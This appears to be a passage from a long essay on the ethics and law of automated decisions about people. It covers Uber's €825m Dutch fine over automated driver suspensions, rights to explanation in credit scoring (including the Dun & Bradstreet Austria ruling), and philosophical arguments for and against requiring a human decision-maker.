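On this reasoning, a private system governs people when it has one-way control over something important to them and they can't reasonably avoid it. A credit bureau governs borrowers, and a hiring vendor may govern job seekers if enough employers in their field use it, but a bakery doesn't govern its customers.

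A dominant music platform is a harder case. Lazar notes that modest effects on each individual can add up to considerable power when one company controls them all, and a platform that picks songs for hundreds of millions of people influences what they come to like. But each listener can overrule its choices in seconds. Musicians are in a weaker position because they lose the largest platform's audience if they leave, so the platform comes much closer to governing them. Lazar's argument would mainly support giving musicians public rules about ranking and removal, with some way to check that the platform follows them. It gives listeners no reason to demand that a person choose their songs.

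### The Uber drivers

Uber's treatment of its drivers led to the largest penalty so far for automated decisions under the GDPR. In 2020 the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a French human rights group, complained on the drivers' behalf to France's data protection regulator, the CNIL. The complaint covered the information Uber gave drivers, transfers of their data outside the EU, and automated decisions to disconnect them, according to the CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026). The case passed to the Dutch regulator, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), because Uber's European headquarters are in the Netherlands.

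The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* reports that there were 171 complainants and that the incidents occurred between 2018 and 2022. The Dutch regulator found that Uber's software temporarily deactivated drivers' accounts over suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and permanently deactivated drivers whose ratings stayed low. Drivers earned nothing through Uber while their accounts were deactivated. Sterling's *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, for Reuters, reports that the suspected frauds included taking needless detours to raise the fare and accepting trips without meaning to complete them. A driver who took a detour around a closed road might look much the same in the data.

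On 21 August 2026 the AP announced a fine of €824,990,000 against Uber for making significant decisions with no human involvement and for not telling drivers enough about them. The AP's deputy chair, Monique Verdier, said a human being should have looked at the decisions first. She was asking for more than a review after the driver had lost the income.

The second ground fits Lazar's publicity requirement closely. Drivers who don't know that software suspended them can't tell whether Uber is following the rules, and they can't easily challenge the suspension. A Swiss digital rights group, PersonalData.io, had to help the French drivers seek data about the decisions. It now plans a class action to get them compensation.

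Uber called the fine disproportionate. It told Reuters that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief, that it had never automated permanent deactivations, and that only 126 drivers in Europe lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021. However, *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers’ rights* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reports Uber as saying that it *no longer* deactivated accounts permanently through automated systems alone, which suggests that it once did. The AP says that the violations have ended. Uber has appealed, and as of 8 October 2026 no court had given a final decision.

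The figure of 126 drivers covers only one year and leaves out every temporary suspension, and the AP hasn't published a total, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026). Dividing the fine by 126 gives about €6.5 million per driver, which therefore overstates the fine per affected driver. The fine also reflects Uber's size, because the legal maximum is 4% of worldwide turnover. For Uber that would have been about €1.78 billion, and the AP imposed a little under half of it.

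Uber's point about brief suspensions deserves more weight. Suppose a human check costs €15 and one check in twenty prevents a mistaken suspension. The check is then worth its cost if a mistake would cost the driver more than €300, ignoring any dishonest drivers the reviewer lets keep working. A permanent deactivation would cost far more than that, but two hours offline would cost far less, so a quick review on request might be enough for a brief suspension.

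A driver suspended from Uber can in principle work through another app, but that app may have few passengers in the town, the driver's good ratings may not carry over, and car payments fall due in the meantime. These drivers have a strong claim that a person should look at the facts before they lose their living. Uber has no public-service mandate and no duty to offer work to everyone with a car and a licence, but that doesn't seem to weaken their claim.

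### The same loss with and without a mandate

To see what a mandate still adds, suppose one city runs its own ride-hailing service, which the law requires to serve every district, and a private company runs an identical app in the next city. Neither city has another ride-hailing app. In each city, the software wrongly flags a driver's detour around a closed road as fraud and suspends the driver for a month, which costs the driver €2,000.

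The two drivers have the same claim to a review, and a person with a map could settle either case in minutes. The mandate matters when a driver objects to a rule rather than a mistake. Suppose both services remove anyone whose average rating falls below 4.6 out of 5. The private company can defend the rule by saying that passengers prefer highly rated drivers and that it makes more money this way. The public service also has to consider whether the rule leaves the outer districts without enough drivers. If it does, residents there have a complaint, even though the software never made a decision about them.

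Voters in the first city can also replace the councillors responsible for the service, which gives the service's power some of the authorisation that Lazar asks for. In the second city, neither the drivers nor the passengers can vote the company out, and the drivers have no other app to use. The drivers depend more on outside rules, such as those the AP enforced against Uber, so the company's lack of a mandate is a poor reason to exempt it from those rules.

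## When an explanation is owed and what it must say

An Uber driver whose account stops working without explanation has to guess what to prove. If the driver knew that the software had wrongly flagged a detour as fraud, they could send in proof that the road was closed. Vredenburgh (2022), in *The Right to Explanation*, bases a general argument on this kind of helplessness. If the argument succeeds, many institutions owe people reasons, whether or not they also owe them a human decision-maker.

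### Why people need to know the rules

Vredenburgh treats a right as a limit on decision-makers' discretion. Such limits are a burden, so she requires a new right to protect an interest that is important, widely shared and under threat. The right must also protect that interest better than the alternatives would, and impose only burdens that nobody could reasonably refuse to accept.

The interest she has in mind is *informed self-advocacy*, the ability to look after one's own interests within an institution. People use it before a decision to adapt to the rules, for example by paying down a credit card before applying for a mortgage, and afterwards to get mistakes corrected. They also use it to influence the rules, as self-employed people might if lenders counted uneven income against them.

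In Kafka's novel *The Trial*, Josef K. can do none of this, because nobody tells him what he is accused of or how the court works. Vredenburgh's real example is Washington, D.C., which began using a complex, proprietary model to evaluate schoolteachers after 2009. Teachers who lost their jobs couldn't find anyone to tell them why. Sarah Bax, a maths teacher, asked how the city could justify judging people by a measure it couldn't explain.

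Hidden rules matter most in a hierarchy that people can't realistically avoid. The people at the top write the rules and hand out benefits and burdens. They may do so for bad reasons, and the people at the bottom often know too little to notice. Vredenburgh counts an institution as unavoidable if what it distributes is too valuable to give up, even if nobody forces people to use it, so her argument covers private companies as well as the state.

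A music service also uses rules that the listener didn't write and can't see. But the listener can leave, or skip a song to get a better one, without knowing why the software picked it. The stakes are also low, and Vredenburgh says the right to explanation doesn't apply to low-stakes decisions. A loan applicant who keeps trying without knowing why they were refused gets more refusals, and each may lower their next score.

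An applicant can't avoid the credit system as a whole, which answers a lender's objection that the applicant can always try another lender. Vredenburgh does allow that if lenders use several different scoring models, no single set of rules matters as much, and each lender can give a less personal explanation.

### Would something cheaper do?

Vredenburgh uses the case of Kyle Behm to argue that people need explanations even when auditors look for unfairness and publish what they find. Behm applied for a series of low-skill service jobs in 2012 and 2013. He was qualified, but every employer turned him down. All the applications included personality tests, and a friend told him he had scored "red", the lowest result. Behm had been diagnosed with bipolar disorder, and his father, a retired lawyer, complained to the US employment discrimination regulator.

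No employer had explained anything to Behm, so a single piece of evidence was apparently enough. But most applicants don't have a lawyer for a father, and a "red" score would mean little to them. They can't tell that an employer has used a bad criterion unless they know why it thought the criterion was relevant. A *normative explanation*, in Vredenburgh's term, gives the rule and the main reasons for it. For example, a lender might say it deducts points for using most of a credit limit because borrowers near their limit default more often.

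To plan ahead, people need a *causal explanation* of what generally leads to the result the rule rewards, such as the habits that help borrowers repay. Neither kind of explanation requires the lender to trace a decision through every line of its software.

A short, general explanation may be useless to the person who gets it, but a detailed, personal one may be too expensive to provide. Vredenburgh thinks institutions can usually give the general rules and offer free expert help to people who can't use those rules on their own.

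Knowing a system's general rules can greatly help people challenge its decisions. The Australian government looked for welfare overpayments with software that spread each person's yearly income evenly across the fortnights of the year. If a casual worker earned A$26,000 in six months and nothing in the other six, the software would assume A$1,000 in every fortnight, and might wrongly conclude that the worker had claimed too much while out of work. Once campaigners had publicised this method, people could spot and correct such mistakes without a personal explanation.

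Indiana's attempt to automate welfare applications shows why some people need more help. Applicants received refusals that cited a "failure to cooperate", which could mean a missing signature. Before automation, they could have called a caseworker to ask what it meant. Vredenburgh sees a stronger case for human experts where an institution imposes harms, as in criminal or welfare cases. Where it distributes benefits, she thinks an AI system could answer many of the questions and humans could help with appeals.

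### Explanation as a condition of trust

A different argument starts from the terms people accept when they sign up for a service. Kim and Routledge, in *Why a Right to an Explanation of Algorithmic Decision-Making Should Exist*, point out that a company using machine learning can't fully foresee what it will do with users' data, or tell them in advance, so they can't give properly informed consent. They think consent can still mean something if it works like accepting a promise. The user trusts the company to answer for whatever it does later, and the company shows it deserves this trust by being ready to explain itself.

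They derive two rights from this. Someone the company has harmed or wronged has a right to a *remedial explanation*. In 2019 David and Jamie Hansson, a married couple who filed joint tax returns, both applied for the Apple Card. He got a credit limit twenty times as high as hers, although her credit score was higher. Customer service blamed the algorithm. Goldman Sachs, the bank behind the card, said it didn't make decisions based on gender, but software can discriminate without using gender directly if other data reveal it. Neither response explained the difference, so Jamie Hansson couldn't know what needed correcting or who was responsible.

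The other right is to an *updating explanation*, and it doesn't depend on any harm. People whose data a company uses should be able to learn how the company has used it, so that they can decide whether to keep trusting the company. On this reasoning, a listener could ask a music service what it had inferred from a year of skips and whether it had passed the data on. The request is reasonable, but it concerns data use, so the service could answer it without explaining why it played a particular song.

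The argument from trust is weaker for loans. Kim and Routledge accept that a right to explanation loses much of its basis when a company doesn't need consent. European lenders can often rely on the contract exception instead of consent, and borrowers consent less freely than listeners do. Vredenburgh's argument fits loans better because it starts from people's lack of choice.

### What to tell the applicant who scored 588

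An explanation can describe how a system treats everyone or how it treated one person. Kim and Routledge call these *generic* and *specific* explanations, and illustrate the difference with a scoring equation. The generic explanation lists the characteristics with the largest weights. The specific explanation lists the characteristics for which the weight multiplied by the person's own value is largest.

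The same difference appears on the invented scorecard, where the applicant needed 620 points. The last column compares the applicant with an invented average for people who score 620.

| Characteristic | Points available | Points lost | Points below the average at 620 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 250 | 50 | 15 |
| Share of credit limit in use | 160 | 90 | 20 |
| Length of credit history | 130 | 60 | 35 |
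| Income against repayments | 210 | 62 | −38 |
| Recent applications for credit | 130 | 30 | 0 |

This applicant lost the most points on credit use (90), income (62) and length of history (60), so these are the main reasons for the refusal. Payment history comes only fourth, though a generic explanation would list it first because it carries the most points.

Even this simple list depends on what the applicant is compared with. It measures points lost from a perfect score, which hardly anyone gets. The official commentary on Regulation B, the US rule on refusal notices, instead suggests comparing applicants with people who scored at or slightly above the cut-off. By that method, length of history becomes the main reason, and income drops out because this applicant does better on it than that group's average. The figures in that column also add up to the 32 missing points. Both lists are true,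 but an applicant who gets the first might waste months looking for a better-paid job.

A *counterfactual explanation* tells the applicant what would have changed the result. Here, 32 more points on any one of credit use, income, length of history or payment history would have been enough. Recent applications alone would not, because the applicant could gain only 30 more points there. Credit use is probably the most helpful factor to mention, since the applicant can change it soon, whereas building a longer credit history takes years.

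The lender also has to explain what the applicant can do to raise the score. Suppose the scorecard gives 70 points for using more than 60% of a credit limit and 105 for using 40% or less. If the applicant owes €3,500 on a €5,000 limit, repaying €1,500 would raise the total score to 623. Repaying it with money borrowed from a friend for a week would raise the score just as much, without making the applicant any more likely to repay the new loan. Vredenburgh thinks that explaining what causes people to repay, rather than which signs the lender looks for, discourages such tricks. It may, but the applicant still needs to know the scoring rule, and borrowing from a friend would still raise the score.

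### Refusal notices in the United States

The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act already requires a lender that turns down a consumer to provide the "principal reasons", normally in an *adverse action notice*. Under Regulation B, the lender can't just say that the applicant failed to reach the required score. It has to give a more specific reason, such as heavy use of existing credit.

Vredenburgh contrasts this with US discrimination law, under which an employer has to justify its hiring practice once there is evidence of unfairness. A lender must give reasons for every refusal, even if no one suspects it of wrongdoing. She thinks the difference makes sense because a single loan decision usually matters more than a single hiring decision.

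If a consumer report contributed to the refusal, the lender must also identify the company that supplied it, according to *Fed's AI Warning Puts Banks' Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (PYMNTS, 2026). The applicant then knows where to look for a mistake. The rule also means that an applicant refused after a rental history check has different rights depending on how the lender got the record.

The same article, from November 2026, reports a Federal Reserve warning that rent and employment records can serve as proxies for unfair lending. For example, a model might deduct points for gaps in employment, which women have more often because they take time off to raise children. A notice that gave "employment history" as the reason would be accurate, but the applicant couldn't tell from it that the model treated women worse. An auditor would have to compare many applicants to find that out.

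Regulators have differed in emphasis. In July 2026 Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's top regulator, said that AI could expand access to credit and that banks should decide for themselves how best to use it (Campbell 2026, *Fed's Bowman*). The OCC, which supervises national banks, has since given its examiners a framework for reviewing banks' AI.

On 23 November, Better Markets, a group that campaigns for tougher financial regulation, criticised the framework, saying the OCC had failed to address the risk of models rejecting creditworthy applicants without a clear reason (NJTODAY.NEWS, *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants*, 2026). Evan LeFlore, Better Markets' director of AI, asked how a bank that couldn't explain a refusal could call its processes credible. His point is about sound banking as much as fairness to borrowers, because a lender that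 doesn't know why it refuses people may be turning away good business.

Better Markets wants a guaranteed explanation for every adverse credit decision made with AI, along with independent audits of lending models. The guarantee would partly repeat what lenders already owe consumers, though examiners could do more to check that the reasons are accurate. The audits would add more, because a refusal notice doesn't show how often the model is wrong.

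### A phone contract for ten euros a month

Europe's leading case on explanations, the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), arose from a mobile phone contract that cost €10 a month. The operator refused the contract to a woman known as CK because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria found that she wasn't creditworthy enough.

CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the company to give her meaningful information about the logic behind the assessment. The company challenged the order in court and said its method was a trade secret. It had sent CK a score and told her it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". In October 2019 an Austrian federal court ruled that this information didn't allow her to understand how the company had arrived at the score.

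CK had won, but she still didn't get an explanation. Vienna's city council was responsible for enforcing the judgment. It refused to act because it thought the company had done enough, although the company had told her nothing new since the ruling. CK then took the council to court.

The Vienna court appointed an expert to work out what the company should disclose. The expert's list included CK's data, the mathematical formula, the value the company had assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges within which that value stayed the same. To let her check this information, the company would also have to provide scores calculated by the same rule over the surrounding year.

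The court wanted some way to check because the company's account didn't fit the facts. The information it had sent CK showed that she had very good credit standing, but the assessment behind the refusal had found that she couldn't be relied on to pay €10 a month.

The Vienna court asked the EU's highest court what the GDPR required. On 27 February 2025, the EU court held that the GDPR's requirement of "meaningful information about the logic involved" amounts to a right to an explanation, a point lawyers had disputed for years. It reasoned that people can't properly contest an automated decision if they don't understand the reasons for it.

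A company must therefore explain the procedure and principles it *actually applied*, however complex the system, clearly enough for the person to understand which of their data it used and how. A formula isn't enough, and neither is a detailed description of every step, because most people couldn't understand either. For the same reason, much of the Vienna expert's list is a poor explanation, though a specialist might find it useful. The court suggested that a counterfactual could be enough, by telling CK how far different data would have changed the result. Dun & Bradstreet would also have to explain why the score it had sent her differed from the assessment behind the refusal.

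A company can't refuse to explain a decision just because it thinks the explanation would reveal a trade secret. It must show the information to the regulator or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. The EU court held that the GDPR ruled out an Austrian law that generally denied people access whenever a trade secret was at risk.

The EU court left it to the Vienna court to apply all this to CK's case. In March 2025 the Austrian data protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), wrote to alert the financial services trade association to the ruling.

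The assessment could matter far beyond a phone contract of ten euros a month, because other companies might buy the same score. Without an explanation, CK had no way of knowing what to correct before they did. An explanation would have required very little of Dun & Bradstreet, while the dispute had continued for more than five years after the first court ruling.

### Opaque models and opaque people

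The duty to explain what a company actually did is hard to meet if nobody can follow its model. The philosopher Scott Robbins argued in 2019 that such a model shouldn't make decisions that need an explanation. He argued that people can judge whether an explanation is acceptable only if they already know which considerations may count, and that a programmer could then write those considerations into ordinary software instead of using an opaque model. Demanding an explanation for a decision that doesn't need one, such as a song recommendation, would only deprive people of useful technology.

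Robbins infers too quickly that if we know which considerations are legitimate, we also know how much weight each should get. A lender may be sure that income and payment history are legitimate considerations but still need data to weigh them. Vredenburgh would let an institution make decisions with a complex model and explain them with simpler rules that approximate the model. The institution could then still benefit from the complex model's potentially more accurate predictions.

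The simpler rules may not match the model's decisions. Suppose they agree with the model on 95% of the 4,000 applicants whom the lender refuses each month. For the other 200, the rules imply approval, so they can't explain the refusal. Those applicants would get either no explanation or a misleading one.

Vredenburgh accepts that some models are too opaque to use. She thinks that if the stakes are high and an institution is distributing harms or entitlements, people must at least be able to understand how to meet its rules. Since she treats credit as an entitlement, her view on loans is fairly close to Robbins's. Lenders may also lose little by choosing a transparent model. In Alcarva's test, the neural network was only somewhat better than logistic regression at ranking borrowers by risk, and it approved relatively fewer applicants from a marginalised group.

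Other critics think the demand for explanations is unfair, and John Zerilli and colleagues argued in 2019 that people often hold algorithms to a higher standard than they hold each other. A loan officer may say that an applicant "seemed unreliable" without knowing what created that impression. Psychologists have found that people can confidently explain a choice with reasons that didn't cause it. Nobody expects the officer to describe what happened in their brain, and Zerilli and colleagues thought that explanations of software should likewise give ordinary reasons rather than describe its inner workings.

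This is a good objection to anyone who wants a lender to publish its source code. It is weaker against Vredenburgh, who asks only for the rules and the reasons for them, and asks the same of human bureaucracies such as Josef K.'s court.

Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh replied to Zerilli and colleagues that a higher standard for algorithms is sometimes justified. One reason to agree is that a bad rule in a lender's software affects every applicant, while an officer's prejudice affects only the people that officer sees. Another is that software is easier to test. The lender can rerun an application with lower credit use and see whether the result changes, but an officer who has already read the file can't judge it afresh with one fact changed.

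Vredenburgh also thinks that explanations of algorithms are comparatively easy to produce, so it is reasonable to expect at least as much explanation for an algorithm's decisions as for a person's. If people apply a double standard, they could remove it by asking loan officers for better explanations instead of accepting worse ones for decisions made by software.

### True reasons for a wrong decision

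The applicant who scored 588 could get an accurate explanation and still not learn that the lender had made a mistake. Suppose again that they lost the 50 points on payment history because of someone else's missed payment, so their correct score is 638. A letter that lists the three largest losses leaves out payment history, which comes fourth. The counterfactual about credit use is also true, but an applicant who follows it will pay down a card when they should be disputing the file.

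Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) argue in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* that this is a general problem. They distinguish *recourse*, which helps people change their circumstances to get a better result, from *contestability*, which helps them show that the decision was wrong. Most research on explaining AI has focused on recourse.

They examine three common methods of explanation: counterfactuals, LIME and Anchors. LIME fits a simple equation to the model's behaviour for people similar to the applicant. Anchors looks for a few facts that almost settle the decision by themselves.

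Suppose LIME indicates that the applicant would have had a better chance by asking for a larger loan. That seems absurd and may well reveal a fault in the model. But the fault might affect only people with slightly different files, and refusing this applicant could still be correct. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that, even when a person's intuition is right, its conflict with any of these explanations shows only that the model is wrong somewhere near that person's case. Most models are wrong somewhere, so a lender has little reason to reverse the refusal.

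Wrong data give the applicant a much stronger argument. A lender that trusts its own scorecard has to accept that 638 is a pass. Freiesleben and colleagues therefore recommend that people see the data a lender used about them and be able to test the model with corrected values. In CK's case, the EU court similarly noted that the right to check one's data is separate from the right to an explanation. From 1 January 2027, an amended Colorado law will require banks to show customers all the data that AI used to deny them a loan or new account, and to let them correct mistakes (Crosman, 2026, *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks*). For an applicant with someone else's missed payment on file, that would be more useful than a list of main reasons.

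The applicant may also have relevant evidence that the model never considered, such as five years of rent paid on time. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that extra information would not, on average, cause a lender with the best possible model to make more mistakes. In practice, the lender may have no model that can use rent receipts, so the applicant has to persuade the lender that they matter.

Disagreement among equally good models is a less obvious kind of evidence. A lender could train 100 models on the same data, changing only arbitrary details such as the random starting point. If 70 refuse the applicant and 30 accept, at least 30 must be wrong, whichever answer is right. The lender would then struggle to defend the refusal as the only reasonable reading of the data.

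That 30% describes the risk the lender took when it picked one of the models, not the chance that this refusal is wrong. If the applicant is too risky, all 70 models that refused were right. Disagreement among the models is a good reason to look at a case again, but by itself it seems too weak a reason to reverse the decision.

Freiesleben and colleagues say the GDPR arguably already gives people rights to all these kinds of evidence. They admit that training extra models and reading people's submissions would be expensive, and that letting applicants test a model could expose company secrets. Limiting each applicant to a few tests would reduce that risk.

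### When reasons are enough

An applicant who accepts both the lender's rules and its facts needs only a good letter. If they used too much of their credit limit, the lender can tell them in the letter what to repay and when to apply again. Having a loan officer read it aloud would not improve the explanation.

Software can often handle a factual mistake too. Once the bureau has removed the missed payment, the lender can run the scorecard again and approve the loan. The lender must be prepared to act on the correction, though, because Vredenburgh warns that an explanation can't overturn a decision if there is no way to appeal. And if the bureau insists that the missed payment was the applicant's, someone or something has to weigh the evidence.

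An applicant who thinks the rule itself is unfair needs more than an explanation, but a loan officer may not be much help, because the officer probably can't change how many points the scorecard gives for a long credit history. A complaint to the lender's managers or its regulator has a better chance of changing the rule, which would help everyone the rule affects.

A human could make the most difference when an applicant has a good answer that nobody designed the software to consider. Suppose they used most of their credit limit last month to pay for a parent's funeral, and an inheritance will soon clear the debt. They learn from the explanation that credit use was the problem, but the online form has no place for their reply.

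## Arguments that the decision-maker must be human

Some loan applicants would want a person to decide even if the lender's file were correct, its scorecard predicted repayment at least as well as a loan officer could, and its refusal letter gave the true reasons. Lawyers and philosophers have defended that wish on several grounds: a person can hear an unexpected reason, judge applicants as individuals, treat them with dignity, face the same kind of judgement in turn, and answer for the result or show mercy.

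Huq rejects a general right to a human decision and has replies to most of these ideas. He was writing about state decisions, such as those on bail and welfare, but most of his objections also apply to banks.

### Being heard

A loan officer who heard about the applicant's funeral debt could treat the high credit use as temporary, without a rule about funerals. If important decisions should consider every relevant reason a person can offer, and nobody can list those reasons in advance, it seems a human must be available to listen.

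Huq cites a case from the data scientist Cathy O'Neil. An automated background check wrongly flagged Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman, and she didn't get the federal housing assistance she had applied for. The mistake was discovered only because one conscientious person looked into the result.

He has several objections to building a right on such cases. Many decisions follow rules that deliberately limit which facts count, so a new fact makes no difference. People with bad cases, whom he calls "Elizabeth Taylors", will also appeal, and a reviewer can't easily tell them from the Catherines. If an Elizabeth wins, she may get a benefit that should have gone to someone in need. If a missing fact matters often, the designers should add it to the system, which would help everyone it affects. Correcting one case at a time may delay that repair.

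Adding the missing fact works well when the reason is common. A lender that gets 50 letters a month about funerals can add a question about them to its form. But suppose there are 1,000 good reasons, each applying to one applicant in 50,000. With 120,000 applications a year, the lender would see each reason two or three times a year, too rarely for a statistical model to learn from. Together, these reasons would affect 2% of applicants, or 2,400 people a year. A loan officer can deal with a reason that has never come up before, and can ask for proof, such as an undertaker's bill, if the story sounds invented.

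Some people think a hearing is valuable even when it changes nothing, because everyone should have their day in court. Huq doubts that American law protects personal participation for its own sake. Criminal defendants may represent themselves, but most have a lawyer, so the law mainly protects their choice of who speaks for them. He also mentions research by the psychologist Tom Tyler and others, who found that people are more willing to obey the law after an official has heard them out. Other researchers have challenged that evidence. Even if the finding is right, it gives the state a good reason to listen but doesn't show that each person is entitled to a human listener.

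Music listeners also have reasons nobody foresaw for rejecting a recommendation. Someone may not want to hear love songs the week after a break-up, but they can skip them without persuading anybody.

### Being judged as an individual

About 8% of borrowers with a score of 588 default, and the lender can't tell which ones will. An applicant with that score may reasonably complain that the lender is refusing them because of what other people did.

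*The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule* (Cen and Raghavan, 2022) turns this complaint into a proposed right. Under this right, a decision-maker shouldn't presume that a rule suits a person merely because it is accurate on average. Before harming someone, the decision-maker must take care to rule out that the person is an exception, and the more serious the harm, the more care they must take. The idea has a precedent in a 1976 US Supreme Court ruling that a state may not make a death sentence automatic, because someone must first consider the offender's character and record and the circumstances of the crime.

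The right depends on three factors. *Harm* is what the person stands to lose. *Individualization* is how much of the person's own situation the rule takes into account. *Uncertainty* is how much doubt remains about the prediction. Some uncertainty comes from a lack of information, and some comes from chance, which no information available at the time could remove. Cen and Raghavan imagine an official who must decide whether to lock up a newborn baby for life in case it grows up to commit murder. Even if the official knew everything there was to know about the baby, its future would still be too uncertain to justify locking it up.

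More individualization can also increase uncertainty. On the earlier figures, the lender breaks even when 6.25% of borrowers default. Suppose it has records of 10,000 past borrowers who scored about 588, of whom 8% defaulted. The group's true risk is then very probably between 7.5% and 8.5%, so the lender can be confident of losing money on average. Now suppose it divides those borrowers into 100 groups, using ten bands for income and ten for time in their job. The applicant's group contains only about 100 past borrowers. If eight of them defaulted, the true risk could plausibly be between 3% and 13%, and the lender no longer knows whether to expect a loss. On this view, it should investigate further before it refuses.

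A lender can violate the right even when its decision is correct. If it tossed a coin for each applicant, some decisions would be correct by luck, but it would not have considered any applicant properly. A careful lender will also sometimes make mistakes without violating the right. Cen and Raghavan suggest a procedure modelled on American employment discrimination lawsuits. The applicant would first show that the lender had neglected one of the three factors. The lender could reply that doing better would have taken too many resources or hurt other people, and the applicant could then propose a practical alternative, such as accepting a year of rent receipts.

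People generalize too. A loan officer who trusts applicants with steady jobs is relying on experience of earlier applicants with steady jobs. Cen and Raghavan accept this objection, but reply that widely used software can fail the same person repeatedly. Its exceptions are also harder to foresee. With some models, changing an input from 23.9 to 24 could reverse the prediction, whereas it would be very odd for a loan officer to reverse a decision over such a small difference.

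These are good reasons to check software carefully, but they don't show that a human must decide. The right to be an exception applies whether a human or a machine decides, and a human can easily fail to respect it. In 2013 Eric Loomis faced charges in Wisconsin over a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part but pleaded guilty to lesser offences, and a judge who had consulted a secret risk score sentenced him to six years in prison. The state's Supreme Court upheld the sentence, though it held that such a score may not be the deciding factor. Cen and Raghavan object that the court relied on the tool's accuracy across many defendants, which didn't show that it suited Loomis. In their view, he didn't get proper consideration as a possible exception, even though his judge was human.

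Huq finds one situation in which evidence about the individual has a special role, and explains it with an example adapted from the philosopher Martin Smith. A laptop's screen is blue 90% of the time, so its owner, who is out, guesses that it is blue now. A friend walks past and thinks she sees a blue screen. If the screen was actually another colour, the owner made an unlucky guess, but there may be something wrong with the friend's eyesight, because her belief is supposed to depend on the screen's colour at that moment.

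The distinction matters when someone assigns blame. Suppose 90% of drivers who take a certain kind of detour are cheating their passengers, and a ride-hailing company suspends them all. It would suspend the honest drivers too, so drivers would gain nothing by having a good reason for the detour. Checking whether the road was closed would give the company evidence about the individual driver, and software can do this as well as a person can. A loan decision is different because it predicts repayment and doesn't blame the applicant, so Huq sees no obvious objection to using statistics.

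Music recommenders generalize about listeners as freely as lenders do about borrowers, and a listener with unusual tastes may well be an exception to those generalizations. But a bad recommendation does so little harm that hardly any care is due to that listener.

### Dignity

Yuval Shany, a scholar of human rights law, thinks a machine's decision can wrong someone even if it is correct. In *The Need for and Feasibility of an International AI Bill of Human Rights* (2025), he writes that algorithms reduce people from unique moral agents to sets of data. He adds that people may find it humiliating to be under the authority of machines and to have no real part in decisions about their own lives. On this view, the bank owes the applicant recognition as a person, which software can't give.

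The argument from dignity depends on what dignity means. Huq cites a 2011 survey that found five meanings in the opinions of US Supreme Court justices alone. Cen and Raghavan distinguish two that bear on automated decisions. One is Kant's idea that all human beings have an inner worth that they can't lose or exchange, whether or not anyone recognizes it. The other is respect for what is particular to each person. The second fits the complaint about the scorecard better, because the scorecard gives the same points to everyone with the same data, whatever else is going on in their lives.

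Human decision-makers can violate dignity too. In 2006 Germany's Constitutional Court struck down a law that allowed the state to shoot down a hijacked plane in some circumstances. A person would have given the order, but the court held that shooting down the plane would treat people as objects.

Huq argues that a machine may even protect dignity better than a human. Someone who goes before an official may have to describe their failings to a powerful stranger, who may judge them hastily or dislike them. He mentions Woebot, a therapy chatbot that users found easier to talk to because they didn't feel judged. An applicant whose debts come from gambling might prefer an online form for the same reason.

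People clearly differ about this, so a defender of the dignity argument can reply that they should be able to choose. Shany's starting point is to respect, as far as possible, a person's choice to opt out of the machine's decision or to challenge it before a human. That supports an opt-out or human review, but not excluding machines altogether, which would force the embarrassed gambler to see a loan officer.

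Few listeners seem to find a personalized playlist degrading, which suggests that sorting people by their data is not degrading in itself. Automated lending is probably different because the software has authority over the applicant, whereas a recommender is there for the listener's use and can be overruled. This would also explain why somemight resent a machine that refused to let them into a nightclub, even though they would lose only an evening out. A listener may still prefer a human DJ. The Institute for Ethics in AI's *A Right to a Human-to-Human Interaction* mentions leisure among the things people may prefer to get from individuals, but adds that not every preference deserves to become a right.

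### Role reversal

Jurors who decide whether a neighbour is guilty know that other citizens could one day judge them. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, call this *role-reversibility*. It gives the juror a sense of "there but for the grace of God", and it makes judgement a kind of self-rule, because the people who judge are also liable to judgement. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson think this is among the best reasons to keep juries, though they don't claim it is why juries first arose. Software can't stand trial, so they suggest, half-jokingly, that the legal system won't be ready for robot judges until robots can be defendants too.

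In a later article, *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice*, Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023) say that role-reversibility is a reason to keep some judgements human even if machines come to produce better outcomes in every respect.

In *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023) replies that role-reversibility serves further ends, which AI judges might achieve by other means. For example, a human judge who could never face punishment might become callous. If the purpose of role-reversibility is to prevent that, strict legal limits on sentences might be enough to restrain an AI judge. Defenders of role-reversibility could answer that its purpose is self-rule. A country under a perfectly fair foreign governor still wouldn't govern itself, and the same might be true of people judged by a perfectly fair machine.

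That answer has some force for criminal trials, where citizens act together to punish a fellow citizen, but much less for loans. A loan officer may have a mortgage and a credit score, but the applicant will never judge the officer's application, and a well-paid officer may never be at much risk of refusal. The bank could come closer to role reversal by making its directors apply for their own mortgages through the same scorecard. The people who set the cut-off would then be subject to it, although software would still make each decision.

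The argument doesn't apply to song recommendations. A DJ is also a listener, but choosing a song for someone isn't passing judgement on them.

### Answerability and mercy

When the Hanssons complained about their unequal Apple Card limits, customer service blamed the algorithm. That was unsatisfying partly because software can't take the blame; it can produce an apology, but it can't resign or make amends. If people the bank has wronged are entitled to have someone answer for it, a human must be responsible.

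It can be hard to find the human responsible for an AI system's decision. Shany points out that a system may pass through many organizations and then behave in ways nobody predicted, which threatens people's right to an effective remedy. A lender might blame the model's supplier, and the supplier might blame the credit bureau's data.

But the person who answers for a decision needn't be the one who made it. A railway manager can answer for a faulty signal without having operated it. A lender could name a director who is responsible for every automated refusal and has the power to change the system. That could well be fairer than blaming a junior officer who approves a hundred refusals a day and can't inspect the model behind them. A judge who sends someone to prison should perhaps have to defend the sentence as their own, but it is less clear why a refused borrower would need someone at the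 bank to do the same.

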